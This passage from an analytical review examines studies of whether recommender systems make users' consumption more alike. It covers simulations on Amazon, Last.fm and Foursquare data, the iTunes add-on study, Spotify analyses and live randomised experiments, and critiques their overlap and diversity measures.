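| Anwar and colleagues | Spread of users' average genres | More alike for algorithms based on past consumption |

The best-supported finding is that recommenders make consumption across a whole population more alike than an oracle would. It holds for random pairs, all pairs and average genres, in three models with quite different users. The random recommender is an exception, as expected.

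The claim that people with similar tastes become too alike holds only for pairs that the recommender matched as similar. When pairs are matched by true preferences, the result reverses for at least two recommenders. There is better evidence that retraining increases overlap. That result was reproduced when the simulation was rebuilt, but the comparison between single and repeated training used the recommender's own pairs both times.

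Aridor and colleagues also agree with Anwar and colleagues that recommendations can make people more alike than they would be choosing alone. They disagree about whether an oracle would also make people more alike, and about the effect on individual consumption. In Aridor and colleagues' model, individual consumption narrowed less with recommendations than without them, but in Anwar and colleagues' model it hardly changed on average under the algorithms based on past consumption.

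Winecoff and colleagues recommend that simulation researchers agree on several core measures and include them in most studies, even those that also need a new measure. For overlap, reporting the all-pairs average and both nearest-neighbour averages would show whether a result depends on how users are paired, with almost no extra computation.

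## Simulations built on real shopping and listening records

In most of the simulations so far, the researchers invented the users' tastes and decided how much each user consumed. Other studies start from real people's histories and simulate what they would have chosen next under a given recommender. Barlacchi and colleagues published two such studies, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* in October 2025 and *The Diversity Paradox revisited* in February 2026. Both report the mean Jaccard index over all pairs of users.

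### How the simulation continues real histories

Both papers use the purchases of about 5,000 Amazon customers in the US who volunteered their records, and the second adds listening records from Last.fm. The first six months of data train the recommender and set up a rule for how users choose on their own. The simulation then runs for 24 months, one day at a time:

1. The users who bought something on that day in the real data become active, and each buys as many items as they really did.
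2. For each purchase, the user follows the recommender with a probability equal to the adoption rate. They pick from a list of 20 recommended items, and items with higher scores are more likely to be picked.
3. If the user does not follow the recommender, they choose alone from a different list. Of the items on it, 40% are popular with everyone, 40% are ones this user has bought often, and 20% are random items the user has never bought.
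4. At the end of each month, the recommender retrains on data that include the simulated purchases.

The researchers repeat the simulations with adoption rates from 0 to 1. At 0, everyone chooses alone, which gives the no-recommendation benchmark. There is no oracle because nobody knows these people's true tastes, so the researchers cannot tell how much of any rise in overlap is excess homogenisation.

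### Overlap on Amazon and Last.fm

In the 2025 paper, the effect on Amazon customers depended on the recommender. As the adoption rate rose from 0 to 1, overlap rose by 110% with LightGCN, a neural network that uses the graph of links between customers and items. Overlap also rose sharply with MultiVAE, another neural method, and moderately with BPR and SpectralCF. It fell slightly with ItemKNN and by 33% with NeuMF, a neural extension of matrix factorisation. NeuMF was also the most accurate system tested, so accurate recommendations don't necessarily make people more alike.

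LightGCN had such a large effect because, at full adoption, it recommended only the 20 most popular items. NeuMF raised sales of niche items too, but mostly to customers who had bought them before, so people stayed in their own niches.

The 2026 paper tested eight recommenders. On Amazon, overlap was more than twice as high at full adoption as at no adoption with three of them: SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2. SpectralCF uses the links between customers and items, BPR is a form of matrix factorisation, and DCN-V2 combines purchase records with details about customers and items. On Last.fm, overlap rose most with DCN-V2, by about 15%, and fell slightly with ItemKNN.

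Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the smaller effect on Last.fm to its larger and sparser catalogue. Another likely reason is that listeners who follow BPR's recommendations mostly play what they would have played anyway, so their consumption sets hardly change. In the paper's accuracy tests, about seven in ten of the artists BPR recommended on Last.fm matched the user's later choices, compared with about one in ten recommended items on Amazon.

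The headline figures describe the extreme case of full adoption. The 35% of Amazon's sales that reportedly came through recommendations would correspond to an adoption rate of roughly 0.35. With the three recommenders that raised overlap most, it rose increasingly fast as the adoption rate approached 1, so at a rate of 0.35 the increase would be less than 35% of the increase at full adoption.

### Recommenders that use little of the catalogue

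The 2026 paper also reports each system's item coverage, the share of the catalogue that it recommends to at least one user. The table shows coverage and accuracy on Amazon before the simulation began. Accuracy is higher when the items people went on to buy are near the top of their recommendation lists. The number of items in the table is coverage multiplied by the 1,448 items in the data.

| Recommender | Item coverage | Number of items | Accuracy (nDCG, 0 to 1) | Among the three strongest homogenisers |
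|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpectralCF | 0.017 | 25 | 0.20 | Yes |
| DCN-V2 | 0.041 | 60 | 0.17 | Yes |
| BPR | 0.075 | 108 | 0.25 | Yes |
| NGCF | 0.390 | 565 | 0.23 | No |
| NeuMF | 0.405 | 587 | 0.30 | No |
| DeepFM | 0.561 | 812 | 0.11 | No |
| ItemKNN | 0.606 | 877 | 0.12 | No |
| SGL | 0.705 | 1,021 | 0.36 | No |

The three systems that made users most alike also had the lowest coverage. Accuracy did not distinguish them from the other systems, since BPR, one of the three, was the third most accurate overall, and the two least accurate systems were not among the three.

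Low coverage forces recommendation lists to overlap. If a system gives everyone ten items from a pool of 25, two users' lists will share at least 10 × 10/25 = 4 items on average, however evenly the system spreads its recommendations. With a pool of 1,021 items, the minimum is about 0.1. But high coverage does not guarantee low overlap. A system could show everyone the same nine hits and fill the tenth place with a different niche item for each user.

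The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from only eight models. If coverage and homogenisation were unrelated, the same three systems would be at the extreme of both about once in 56 times. But nobody predicted the pattern, and poor tuning could cause low coverage and high overlap separately. On Last.fm, the pattern holds at the low-coverage end. DCN-V2 had the lowest coverage and raised overlap the most, while ItemKNN, which lowered overlap slightly, had the second-highest coverage. A better test would make a single recommender draw on more of the catalogue and see whether overlap falls.

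*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* reports a simulation in which a language model plays each customer. Two of the four recommenders, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, score every item in the catalogue. The other two, TIGER and OneRec, are generative, meaning they write out a short code for each item they recommend, much as a language model writes text. OneRec is built on a language model. The simulated customers see lists of five items, and the recommenders retrain after each of 15 rounds.

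| Mean pairwise Jaccard of lists in the last round | Office products | Toys and games |
|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.223 | 0.050 |
| Mamba4Rec | 0.138 | 0.037 |
| TIGER | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| OneRec | 0.064 | 0.057 |

OneRec had the highest item coverage and the lowest overlap on office products, but the lowest coverage and the highest overlap on toys and games. The study concludes that generative recommenders generally make users' lists converge more slowly, but its figures for toys and games support this only for TIGER. Each figure comes from a single run, and the study has no condition without recommendations.

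On toys and games, TIGER had the lowest overlap but the highest Gini coefficient, 0.97. Both are possible because, by the popularity identity, a few items that nearly everyone sees add far more overlap than hundreds of moderately popular ones. If a system spread its recommendations evenly over 3% of the 11,924 toys and games, the Gini coefficient would be 0.97, but the Jaccard index of two lists would average about 0.007.

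The Jaccard index of customers' lists can also miss convergence when the lists contain different but similar items. The first part of each TIGER code stands for a broad group of related products. For office products, the ten most common groups accounted for 27% of TIGER's recommendations in the first round and 87% in the last. Customers were seeing different items from the same few groups.

### Comparing adoption rates and following users over time

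Barlacchi and colleagues compare the final results of their simulations at different adoption rates, and they also follow users month by month at a fixed rate. The first comparison isolates the recommender's effect within the simulation, because each run starts from the same data and has the same number of purchases. The month-by-month changes also include the effects of anything else that happens as the records grow.

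In the 2026 paper's Amazon simulations, overlap rose over the 24 months at every adoption rate, quickly at first and then more slowly. Part of this rise is probably the volume effect, because users' cumulative sets of items grow each month. But overlap was also consistently higher at higher adoption rates, which is the evidence that recommenders contribute to it.

In the 2025 paper, LightGCN and NeuMF were the two most different systems. At an adoption rate of 0.8, overlap rose steadily over time with LightGCN but stayed flat with NeuMF.

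The two analyses of Last.fm are hard to reconcile. In the first, which covers the final results, most recommenders increased overlap as adoption rose. In the second, which tracks overlap over time, Barlacchi and colleagues report that higher adoption went with lower overlap, averaged across recommenders. The last month of the second analysis should match the first. The changes were small in both, but the direction of the average effect is uncertain.

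### The claim that individual diversity rises while collective diversity falls

Both papers also test the "diversity paradox", in which each person's consumption becomes more diverse while consumption overall becomes more concentrated. In the 2025 paper, the average Gini coefficient of a customer's own purchases fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender, as adoption went from none to full. Barlacchi and colleagues interpret this as a rise in individual diversity. The fall came mostly from medium and heavy buyers, and the lightest buyers hardly changed. The Gini coefficient for all purchases combined rose with most recommenders, by up to 28% with LightGCN. In the 2026 paper, SpectralCF raised the combined coefficient from 0.71 to 0.95 on Amazon.

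The individual Gini coefficient is a poor measure of variety because it measures how evenly a person spreads their purchases over the items they bought, not how many different items they bought. Someone who buys coffee five times and tea five times has a coefficient of 0, which counts as perfect diversity. If they then buy eight other products once each, their coefficient rises to 0.36, so they appear less diverse even though they have bought five times as many different products.

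The coefficient can also rise over time when a person's habits stay the same. Suppose a customer buys coffee every month and detergent every four months. After the first month, they have bought each once, so the coefficient is 0. After two years, they have bought coffee 24 times and detergent six times, so it is 0.30. Longer purchase records alone could therefore produce the fall in individual diversity over time that Barlacchi and colleagues attribute to the feedback loop.

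Higher adoption of the recommender made people spread their purchases more evenly, but they did not necessarily try more things. Barlacchi and colleagues note that with SpectralCF on Last.fm, listeners mainly shifted their attention among artists they already played.

### Restaurants and bars in New York and Tokyo

*The urban impact of AI* (Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo, 2026) provides stronger evidence that people can try new things and still converge. It simulates recommendations of places to visit, using records from Foursquare, an app on which people log the venues they visit. The New York data cover 1,083 people and 23,459 venues. The simulation takes the time and type of each visit, such as a restaurant trip on a certain day, from the real data and generates only the choice of venue. It runs for about three months, and the recommender retrains weekly.

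Users who choose on their own follow a standard model of human movement. They either return to a familiar place, most likely one they visit often, or try a new one nearby. The chance of trying a new place falls as they get to know more places, from about 37% for someone who has visited ten different places to about 26% for someone who has visited 50.

With MultiVAE at full adoption, the average individual Gini coefficient fell from about 0.2 to 0.09, and the coefficient for all visits combined rose by 47% to 0.70. With ItemKNN, the combined coefficient fell by about 7%. The results for Tokyo were similar.

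Mauro and colleagues then looked separately at first-time visits. In the original data, the most popular tenth of venues accounted for 33% of all links between a person and a venue they had visited. With full adoption of MultiVAE, it accounted for 57% of the links to venues that were new to the person, so people were exploring largely the same places. The comparison may overstate MultiVAE's effect because it sets new visits against all earlier ones, and people may well try popular places first without any recommender. First-time visits by users choosing alone would be a better baseline.

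The study compares how the 50 most active users divided their visits among the 50 most popular venues, and does not report the Jaccard index. These users became more similar to one another with MultiVAE but not with ItemKNN. Restricting the comparison to popular venues leaves out most of the places where people could differ.

The same study also uses a network that is a closer measure of pairwise overlap. Two people are linked if they visited the same venue in the same period, so a link means their Jaccard index for that period is above zero. With MultiVAE, the share of linked pairs rose from 11% to 90% among the 15 best-connected people, and from almost zero to 13% among people at the edge of the network. With ItemKNN, both shares stayed nearly the same.

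The simulation does not limit how many people a venue can hold. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (2026) points out that any number of people can play a song without affecting one another, whereas visitors to a venue share the same space. A full restaurant would turn people away, so real visits could not become as concentrated as simulated ones.

### How much depends on the assumed choices of unaided users

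All these results compare a recommender with simulated people choosing alone, so they depend on how the researchers model those choices. In both papers by Barlacchi and colleagues, a user choosing from their list of candidates gives each item a utility:

utility = *c* + *G* × log(1 + *s*) + λ/(1 + *s*) + random noise

Here *s* is how often all users combined have bought the item, *G* is the Gini coefficient of the user's own purchases, λ sets a boost for rare items and *c* is the user's average number of purchases. The chance of choosing an item is proportional to *e*^(utility/τ), where τ sets how random the user's choices are.

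No term in this formula represents how much the user likes a particular item. *c* is the same for every item, so it does not affect the choice, and the other terms depend on the item's popularity or on chance. Personal taste enters only through the candidate list, 40% of which comes from the user's own history. Suppose one candidate has sold 1,000 times and another ten times. If τ is 1 and we ignore the noise and the boost for rare items, a user with a *G* of 0.5 is about 9.5 times as likely to choose the more popular one, and a user with a *G* of 0.2 is about 2.5 times as likely.

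Barlacchi and colleagues describe this rule as a compromise between choosing by popularity and choosing at random. If it makes unaided users more alike than real people would be, the simulations understate how much recommenders raise overlap, and NeuMF's 33% reduction may partly reflect a baseline in which users choose popular items too often. If the random candidates make unaided users too different, the error would be in the opposite direction. Neither paper compares the simulated users' overlap at an adoption rate of 0 with the overlap in real purchases from the same 24 months. That comparison could help settle the question, but it would be imperfect because the real customers had seen Amazon's own recommendations.

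Hazrati and Ricci tested choice rules against records from a shop for sports and health products. The records showed which 12 recommendations each user saw and which ones they clicked. Hazrati and Ricci trained two choice models on the earlier records and used them to simulate the later clicks. A machine-learning model based on decision trees was better at predicting what an individual would click, but a multinomial logit model was better at reproducing how clicks were spread over the products, including the Gini coefficient and the share of the catalogue that anyone clicked. The logit model has the same general form as the rule Barlacchi and colleagues use.

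A rule that predicts individuals well can therefore describe the whole population less accurately. The logit model's success is mildly encouraging for the Amazon simulations, but Hazrati and Ricci fitted their model to choices from known lists. They concede that in their earlier simulation they could only tune the rule to match the real Gini coefficient, because they did not know which items people had been choosing between. The Amazon and Last.fm records also lack this information. Hazrati and Ricci did not test whether either model reproduces the overlap between pairs of users.

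### Product categories and the size of consumption sets

The "items" in the Amazon data are product categories, as confirmed in the 2025 paper. There are about 500 products per category, so two customers who share a category may have bought none of the same products. If a recommender led one coffee drinker to beans and another to capsules, their purchases would differ more, but the simulation would record no change.

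Users can buy the same item repeatedly, so the size of their consumption sets can vary even when the number of purchases is fixed. But the volume effect is unlikely to explain LightGCN's 110% rise. At full adoption, its customers chose from the same 20 best sellers for two years, so their sets could grow by only about 20 items. Customers choosing alone kept encountering unfamiliar items and probably ended up with larger sets.

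The index may understate how alike LightGCN's customers became, because it seems to include purchases from before the simulation, and a cumulative set of purchases changes slowly when people start buying different things.

NeuMF's 33% fall in overlap is more open to doubt. Customers who received its recommendations often bought niche items again, which may have kept their sets small. If everyone chose at random from the 1,561 categories in the 2025 data, cutting each set from 60 categories to 40 would lower the average Jaccard index by about a third. Reporting average set sizes, or the overlap expected by chance, would show how much of the fall came from what people bought rather than from smaller sets.

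### Why the two Amazon results differ

Four recommenders appear in both papers, and two of them behaved differently on Amazon. BPR and SpectralCF raised overlap moderately in 2025 but more than doubled it in 2026. The choice formula was the same, but several other things changed:

| | 2025 paper | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Years of data | 2018 to 2022 | 2018 to 2020 |
| Customers kept | At least one purchase every month | Active in at least three months of each year |
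| Number of customers | 2,191 | 1,021 |
| Data used for retraining | Latest four months | Everything so far in the first year, then the latest 12 months plus the initial data |
| Runs per setting | 3 | 5 |

The customer counts do not fit the stated rules. Anyone who bought something every month was also active in at least three months of each year, so the 2026 rule should have kept more people, but it kept half as many. At least one paper must have applied another filter that it does not describe.

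The longer memory in 2026 could have strengthened the feedback loop by keeping old best sellers in the training data. Mauro and colleagues similarly compared retraining MultiVAE on all past visits in the New York data with retraining it on a moving window of fixed length, and the results were nearly identical. They also found slightly stronger effects when they retrained the model weekly instead of daily, which suggests that more frequent retraining does not always increase concentration.

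The same algorithm can also have different effects in different settings. LightGCN made Amazon customers more alike than any other system did in 2025, but in New York it slightly reduced the concentration of visits except at full adoption. The New York simulation recommends only places of the right type near the user, so people in different parts of the city cannot all receive the same list. ItemKNN was more consistent, slightly reducing overlap on Amazon in 2025 and on Last.fm, as well as concentration in New York.

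## Real listeners before and after they received recommendations

Hosanagar and colleagues had records of the music people acquired before and after installing a recommender, so they could observe how people chose without recommendations, which simulations have to assume. Overlap rose sharply after installation, and the researchers attributed about half of the rise to people acquiring more music.

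### The iTunes add-on and its users

The recommender was a free add-on to iTunes, Apple's music player. When a user played a song, the add-on suggested songs by the six artists most similar to that song's artist, which the user could sample and buy. The company behind it also ran a website where users could browse the play histories of people with similar libraries.

Most retailers cannot compare customers before and after recommendations, because customers see recommendations from their first visit. This company could, because when a user registered, the add-on copied a history file that listed every song the user had ever added to iTunes and the date it was added. After that, the add-on reported each new song, wherever the user had obtained it. The paper calls all these additions "purchases", but many may not have been bought.

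The treated group joined in March 2007, and the researchers compared their additions in January and February with those in March and April. The controls joined in May or later, so their history files covered the same four months without the add-on. All users in the study had used iTunes since at least August 2006, so few were still copying their old CDs onto the computer. Some treated users joined late in March and spent much of the "after" period without recommendations, which would make the effect look smaller.

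Treated users and controls differed at the outset, for example in the size of their music libraries, so Hosanagar and colleagues used propensity score matching. They used each person's earlier behaviour to estimate how likely that person was to be in the treated group, then paired treated users with controls who had similar probabilities. This left 858 people in each group. An earlier version of the study, *Recommender Systems and their Effects on Consumers* (Fleder, Hosanagar and Buja, 2009), used 1,794 treated users and 858 controls without matching.

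### Linked pairs and the Jaccard index

In the study's easiest measure to interpret, two users are linked if they both added songs by the same artist during the same two months. The researchers used it to check their main measure, the average cosine similarity between users' counts of songs by each artist. The table shows both measures for the matched groups.

| | Treated, before | Treated, after | Controls, before | Controls, after |
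|---|---|---|---|---|
| Songs added per user | 113 | 202 | 124 | 114 |
| Linked pairs | 24% | 46% | 20% | 20% |
| Linked pairs, equal volume | 24% | 35% | 19% | 20% |
| Mean cosine similarity | 0.0097 | 0.0158 | 0.0081 | 0.0090 |
| Mean cosine similarity, equal volume | 0.0098 | 0.0133 | 0.0079 | 0.0091 |

The researchers estimated the add-on's effect by subtracting the change among controls from the change among treated users, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes any trend that affected both groups, such as many people buying the same hit album in March. The share of linked pairs rose by 23 percentage points more among treated users than among controls.

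Two users are linked if the Jaccard index of their artist sets is above zero, however large it is, as in the venue network that Mauro and colleagues built. Two people who each added 50 artists and share one have an index of 1/99, or about 0.01, but they count as much as two people with identical sets. If a pair goes from one shared artist to twenty, the measure does not change.

The share of linked pairs can thus exaggerate or hide changes in how much users overlap. Among treated users, that share rose by 92%, while mean cosine similarity, which reflects how much two users share, rose by 63%. Both measures remained low. Even with recommendations, more than half of all pairs had no artist in common over two months.

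### How much of the rise came from volume

Treated users added 78% more songs after joining, while controls added slightly fewer than before. Larger sets overlap more by chance, so Hosanagar and colleagues separated the volume effect from the product-mix effect. They randomly sampled as many of the treated users' March and April songs as the group had added in January and February. They also brought the controls to the same total, then recalculated overlap and averaged the results over 1,000 draws.

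When Hosanagar and colleagues equalised volume, the extra rise in linked pairs fell from 23 points to 10. They therefore attribute about 44% of that extra rise to product mix and 56% to volume. Mean cosine similarity gives almost the same split.

When few pairs of listeners are linked by at least one shared artist, the proportion of linked pairs is very sensitive to how many artists each person listens to. If shared artists are scattered at random among pairs, with an average of *m* per pair, the proportion of linked pairs is 1 − *e*^(−*m*), so a proportion of 24% corresponds to an *m* of about 0.27. If everyone's set of artists doubles in size and people choose artists in the same way as before, *m* quadruples to about 1.1. The proportion of linked pairs then rises to 67%, nearly three times its original level, while the mean Jaccard index only doubles. At much higher volumes, almost every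 pair would already be linked, so further growth would barely change the proportion.

In the 2009 version, product mix explained much less of the increase. The share of linked pairs rose from 23% to 46% among treated users and stayed at 19% among controls. With volume equalised, it rose from 23% to 27% among treated users (p = 0.03) and from 12% to 13% among controls. Product mix therefore accounted for about 4 of the 22 points, or 18%.

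The resampling method probably explains part of the difference between the two versions. Fleder and colleagues sampled with replacement, which picks some songs several times and leaves others out, so users have fewer different artists. The controls' records needed very little reduction in volume, yet resampling cut their initial share of linked pairs from 19% to 12%. The treated users' "before" figure stayed at 23%, which suggests that resampling lowered only their "after" figure, and that would make the product-mix effect look too small. In the 2014 version, equalising volume hardly affected the controls' figures, so the researchers seem to have changed the procedure.

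### Equal numbers of songs, different numbers of artists

Both versions equalise the number of songs but measure overlap in artists, so someone who adds ten songs could have a consumption set of anywhere from one to ten artists. If recommendations led people to spread the same number of songs over more artists, their sets would grow and overlap would rise, even if nobody moved towards the artists that others were choosing. This rise would count as product mix in the study, but as a volume effect if volume were defined as the number of distinct items.

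The 2014 paper's artist counts suggest that this happened. One table gives 31,395 artists for the treated group before they joined, and another gives 9,709 unique artists. These numbers are consistent only if the larger one counts an artist once for every user who added them. On that reading, the average consumption set grew from 37 artists to 66, by the same proportion as the number of songs. If people had just added more songs from their usual mix of artists, they would have repeated artists more often, and the number of artists would have grown more slowly than the number of songs.

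Under the random-scatter assumption, this growth in set size would raise the share of linked pairs from 24% to about 58%, more than the 46% the researchers observed. The estimate is rough, and large differences between light and heavy listeners would lower it. But it suggests that larger sets could explain the entire rise, without any shift towards the same artists.

The figures for concentration are consistent with this. The Gini coefficient for the treated group's purchases fell from 0.906 to 0.877, while that of the controls barely changed. With volume equalised, the treated group's coefficient still fell, from 0.897 to 0.879. If each user had kept the same number of artists, more evenly spread purchases would normally have reduced the number of artists that pairs of users shared. Hosanagar and colleagues similarly conclude that the add-on increased commonality by widening what people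 listened to, not by sending everyone to the same items.

The resampling also equalises the group's total number of songs across the two periods, but not each person's. In the paper's worked example, one user has 17 songs before recommendations and 21 in the equalised sample, while another goes from 9 to 5. Drawing the same number of distinct artists for each user in both periods would give a cleaner estimate of how far people moved towards the same music.

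### Whether listeners split into groups

To check whether users had split into separate groups, which the average might not show, Hosanagar and colleagues sorted them into five clusters by the artists they added before the treated group joined. They then compared how similarity changed within and between clusters.

Relative to controls, users who received recommendations became more alike both within and between clusters. With consumption volume equalised, similarity between clusters still rose, but the change within clusters was close to zero (p = 0.90). People who listened to different music became more alike, which is the opposite of what Sunstein and Pariser feared.

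Within clusters, similarity fell among treated users, but it fell further among controls. Some people land in the same cluster because they happened to add the same artists in the two months used for clustering, and they tend to have less in common in the next two. Without a control group, a researcher could mistake this drop for fragmentation.

The clusters were loose, which limits what the test can show. Before recommendations, treated users in the same cluster had a mean cosine similarity of only 0.02, compared with 0.006 for those in different clusters. A small community of devoted fans could have become less similar to everyone else without much effect on the averages for five large clusters.

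According to the paper, the add-on could make people more alike because two listeners who play the same artist see the same six suggestions, and the lists for two related artists may have a name in common. Among pairs that were already linked, 67% of treated pairs were still linked after recommendations, compared with 38% of control pairs. With volume equalised, the figures were 44% and 29%.

Hosanagar and colleagues also looked at unlinked pairs. They expected the add-on to link two users more often if a third user shared an artist with each of them, since such users probably play related music. In the treated group, 41% of these pairs became linked, compared with 23% of pairs one step further apart. Among controls, the figures were 16% and 6%. People with related tastes evidently tend to find the same artists without the add-on, so the higher rate among closer pairs is weak evidence that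 its lists were responsible.

### Self-selection and the users who left

Nobody assigned people to the two groups at random. Someone might install a music add-on just as they become more interested in new music, in which case they would have added more artists even without recommendations.

All the controls eventually chose the same add-on, which makes them a better comparison than people who never wanted it. Hosanagar and colleagues argue that most of the difference in timing came from when people heard about the product, since it was the first of its kind for iTunes. Matching removed most of the measured differences in earlier behaviour, reducing the gap in library size from 0.23 standard deviations to 0.07, but it cannot remove unmeasured differences. Matching may also have changed the size of the effect, because the matched treated users increased their additions by 78%, compared with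 51% for all 1,794 treated users in the 2009 version.

As further checks, the researchers compared January with February, before either group had the add-on, and found no significant difference in how similarity was changing. They also split the controls into those who joined in May and those who joined in July or August. In May and June, when only the earlier joiners had the add-on, their mean cosine similarity rose by 0.0048 more than that of the later joiners, or by 0.0028 with volume equalised. The main comparison gave effects of 0.0052 and 0.0023, respectively.

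These checks make it unlikely that a gradual trend or something peculiar to March 2007 explains the change. They do not rule out a sudden burst of interest in music that leads people both to install the add-on and to look for new artists, since the May joiners could have had the same burst. The number of songs that users added jumped around the day they joined, as it would whether the recommendations or a burst of interest caused the change.

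The data source also changed when a user joined, from the history file to the add-on's live reports. If the history files omitted songs that users had deleted, additions would appear to jump when users joined, and overlap would rise with them. The paper describes the files as complete, which would rule out this problem.

About half of the treated users uninstalled the add-on before the end of April, and the main results exclude them. People who found the suggestions useful were presumably more likely to stay, so the results probably overstate the effect on everyone who tried it. Hosanagar and colleagues estimated the average effect by replacing half of the treated group with randomly chosen controls, assuming that people who left went back to their old behaviour.

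In this mixed group of everyone who installed the add-on, linked pairs rose by 11 points more than among controls, or by 4 points with volume equalised, and both results were statistically significant. The rise in mean cosine similarity was also significant, but not once volume was equalised (p = 0.12), so the evidence for a product-mix effect in this group depends on the measure. The results for those who stayed may be more relevant to a service where people cannot switch recommendations off, though people who dislike the suggestions could still ignore them.

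### How far a 2007 add-on resembles current recommenders

The add-on's artist-to-artist similarities were about 90% content-based and 10% collaborative, so it had little of the feedback loop that collaborative filtering creates. It was also less personalized than many current systems, because its suggestions depended on the artist playing rather than the listener's whole history. Everyone who played a given artist saw the same list, which would tend to make users more alike.

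The results also combine the effects of the add-on and the company's website. A user who copied a song from someone else's play history on the website immediately had an artist in common with that person. The data cannot show how much of the rise came from browsing the website and how much came from the suggestions in iTunes.

The records are nearly two decades old, from a time when people collected songs in libraries. Adding a song took some effort and often money. A streaming subscriber can play a suggested song at no extra cost and may never hear it again, so recommendations could affect what people stream in a month quite differently from what they added to their libraries in a month.

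### Later studies of streaming

Few later observational studies measure overlap between users. Pappalardo and colleagues surveyed many articles on diversity, concentration and polarisation, but their list of outcomes has no separate category for overlap between pairs of users. Comparable before-and-after studies of shoppers or short-video viewers are also hard to find. Research on music streaming mostly concerns how varied each user's own listening is.

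The largest such study is *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020), which covers over 100 million users and about 70 billion plays in July 2019. The researchers represented each song as a list of 40 numbers, learned from more than 850 million playlists, so that songs that often appear together have similar lists. They then scored each user by the average cosine similarity between the songs they played and the average of those songs' lists, so a high score means narrow listening. Unlike a count of distinct songs, this score distinguishes someone who plays two Beatles songs from someone who plays a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

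Anderson and colleagues calculated separate variety scores for music that users chose themselves and music that Spotify chose, such as personalised playlists and radio stations. For the vast majority of users, the music they chose themselves was more varied than the music Spotify chose. Between July 2018 and July 2019, users whose listening became more varied tended to shift towards choosing their own music.

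Neither result shows that recommendations narrowed anyone's listening. As the researchers point out, people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they want something different. The category of music chosen by Spotify also includes playlists compiled by human editors, so it does not show the effect of the algorithms alone.

The Spotify and iTunes results may both hold, because the studies measure different things. People in the iTunes study added more artists after they began to receive recommendations. Someone who discovers 30 new artists who all sound alike has a larger consumption set but may have narrower taste by Spotify's measure. The iTunes study also compares people's additions before and after joining, while the Spotify study compares two parts of the same person's listening.

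The Spotify scores measure only within-user diversity, so they cannot show whether users became more alike. *Follow the guides* (2021) has a similar limitation because it measured how often listeners on the streaming service Deezer repeated songs and how popular those songs were. Algorithmic and editorial recommendations could push these measures in opposite directions, depending on the type of listener. *Streaming Platforms, Filter Bubbles, and Cultural Inequalities* (Coavoux and Aussant, 2025) reports evidence against the filter bubble and finds that platforms widen the gap between social groups in how varied their consumption is. It, too, studies the diversity of consumption rather than the items that pairs of people share.

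*Mechanisms of cultural diversity in urban populations* uses Deezer logs from France, Brazil and Germany for four weeks in 2023, which mark each play as either the user's own choice or an algorithm's. A researcher could use such logs to calculate the mean pairwise Jaccard overlap separately for each kind of listening, with the same users and the same number of distinct songs per user. But listeners may search for songs they first heard through a recommendation. The logs would record those plays as the users' own choices, so the comparison could understate how much recommendations had made users' listening more alike.

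## Randomised experiments on live services

The iTunes users chose when to install the add-on, so a burst of interest in music could explain part of the change that followed. A randomised experiment avoids this problem because it randomly assigns which recommendations each user sees. Several services have run such experiments, but none of those below reports the mean pairwise Jaccard index, so the recommendations' effect on overlap must mostly be inferred.

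| Experiment | Comparison | Similarity between users | Within-user diversity | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online retailer, 2013 | Collaborative filtering against no recommendations | No measure | No consistent change | Rose |
| Spotify podcasts, 2019 | Personalised against popular podcasts | Fell (by category) | Fell | Fell |
| MovieLens, 2021 | Recommended films against similar films held back | No measure | No measure | No measure |
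| Netflix, 2025 | Updated recommender against an older version | No measure | Slightly more titles per user | Fell |

### An online shop with and without recommendations

In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar (2017) analysed two weeks of data from the Canadian website of a large North American retailer. About 77% of the 1,138,238 visitors saw no recommendations. On each product page, the rest saw a panel headed either "People who viewed this item also viewed" or "People who purchased this item also purchased". Both panels used item-based collaborative filtering to select products.

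Both filters made sales more concentrated, and the purchase-based filter had the larger effect. It raised the Gini coefficient in 15 of the shop's 16 departments, although only seven of the increases were statistically significant. In home and pets, the coefficient rose from 0.68 to 0.80. Niche products sold more with recommendations than without, but popular products gained more.

The popularity identity implies that customers probably had more purchases in common as a result. Lee and Hosanagar got similar results when they ignored repeat purchases, so repeat purchases do not explain the change. The overlap was still tiny. The top subcategory's share of purchases rose from 2.2% to 5.6% with the purchase-based filter. If every customer bought one item, the chance that two customers both bought from that subcategory would rise from about 0.05% to 0.3%.

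The experiment provided little evidence about within-user diversity because only 16,774 visitors bought anything, and most of them bought one item. The researchers also calculated each person's Gini coefficient over all subcategories, including the hundreds from which that person bought nothing, so the average was about 0.998 in every group.

To explain the concentration, Lee and Hosanagar drew a network that linked two subcategories if any customer had bought from both. With the purchase-based filter, the top five subcategories were each linked to 52 others on average, compared with 36 in the control group. Together they made up 14.5% of sales, compared with 10% in the control group. The researchers concluded that customers explored more widely but tended to explore the same things. This is plausible, but the network does not measure how much any two customers' purchases overlapped.

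*Recommendation technologies and consumption diversity* (2022) reports a similar pattern in a laboratory shopping experiment. Participants who saw recommendations looked at more diverse products than those who did not, but bought less diverse ones. These findings are about product diversity, not overlap between shoppers. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), Matt and colleagues ran experiments at an online music store and found that collaborative filtering made sales more diverse than no recommendations in one experiment and less diverse in a later one.

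### Spotify users whose listening became less alike

The Spotify experiment in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* covered 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks, each saw a shelf of ten podcasts on the app's home screen. A neural network chose the treatment group's podcasts using each person's music history and demographic details. The control group saw the podcasts most popular with people of the same gender, age group and country.

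Personalisation raised the number of podcast streams per user by 29%. Among people who played any podcasts, the variety of categories each person heard was 11.5% lower in the treatment group. The researchers also measured how far each listener was from the group's average:

intragroup diversity = average of [1 − cos(listener's category mix, group's average mix)]²

This rose from 0.710 in the control group to 0.753 in the treatment group, so listeners did become more different from one another.

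Intragroup diversity has two problems as a measure. First, it can rise just because each person's listening becomes narrower. Suppose four categories are equally popular and each listener splits their time evenly between two of them. Intragroup diversity is then about 0.09. If each listener switches to just one category and all four stay equally popular, it rises to 0.25, even if no two people play the same podcast before or after the switch.

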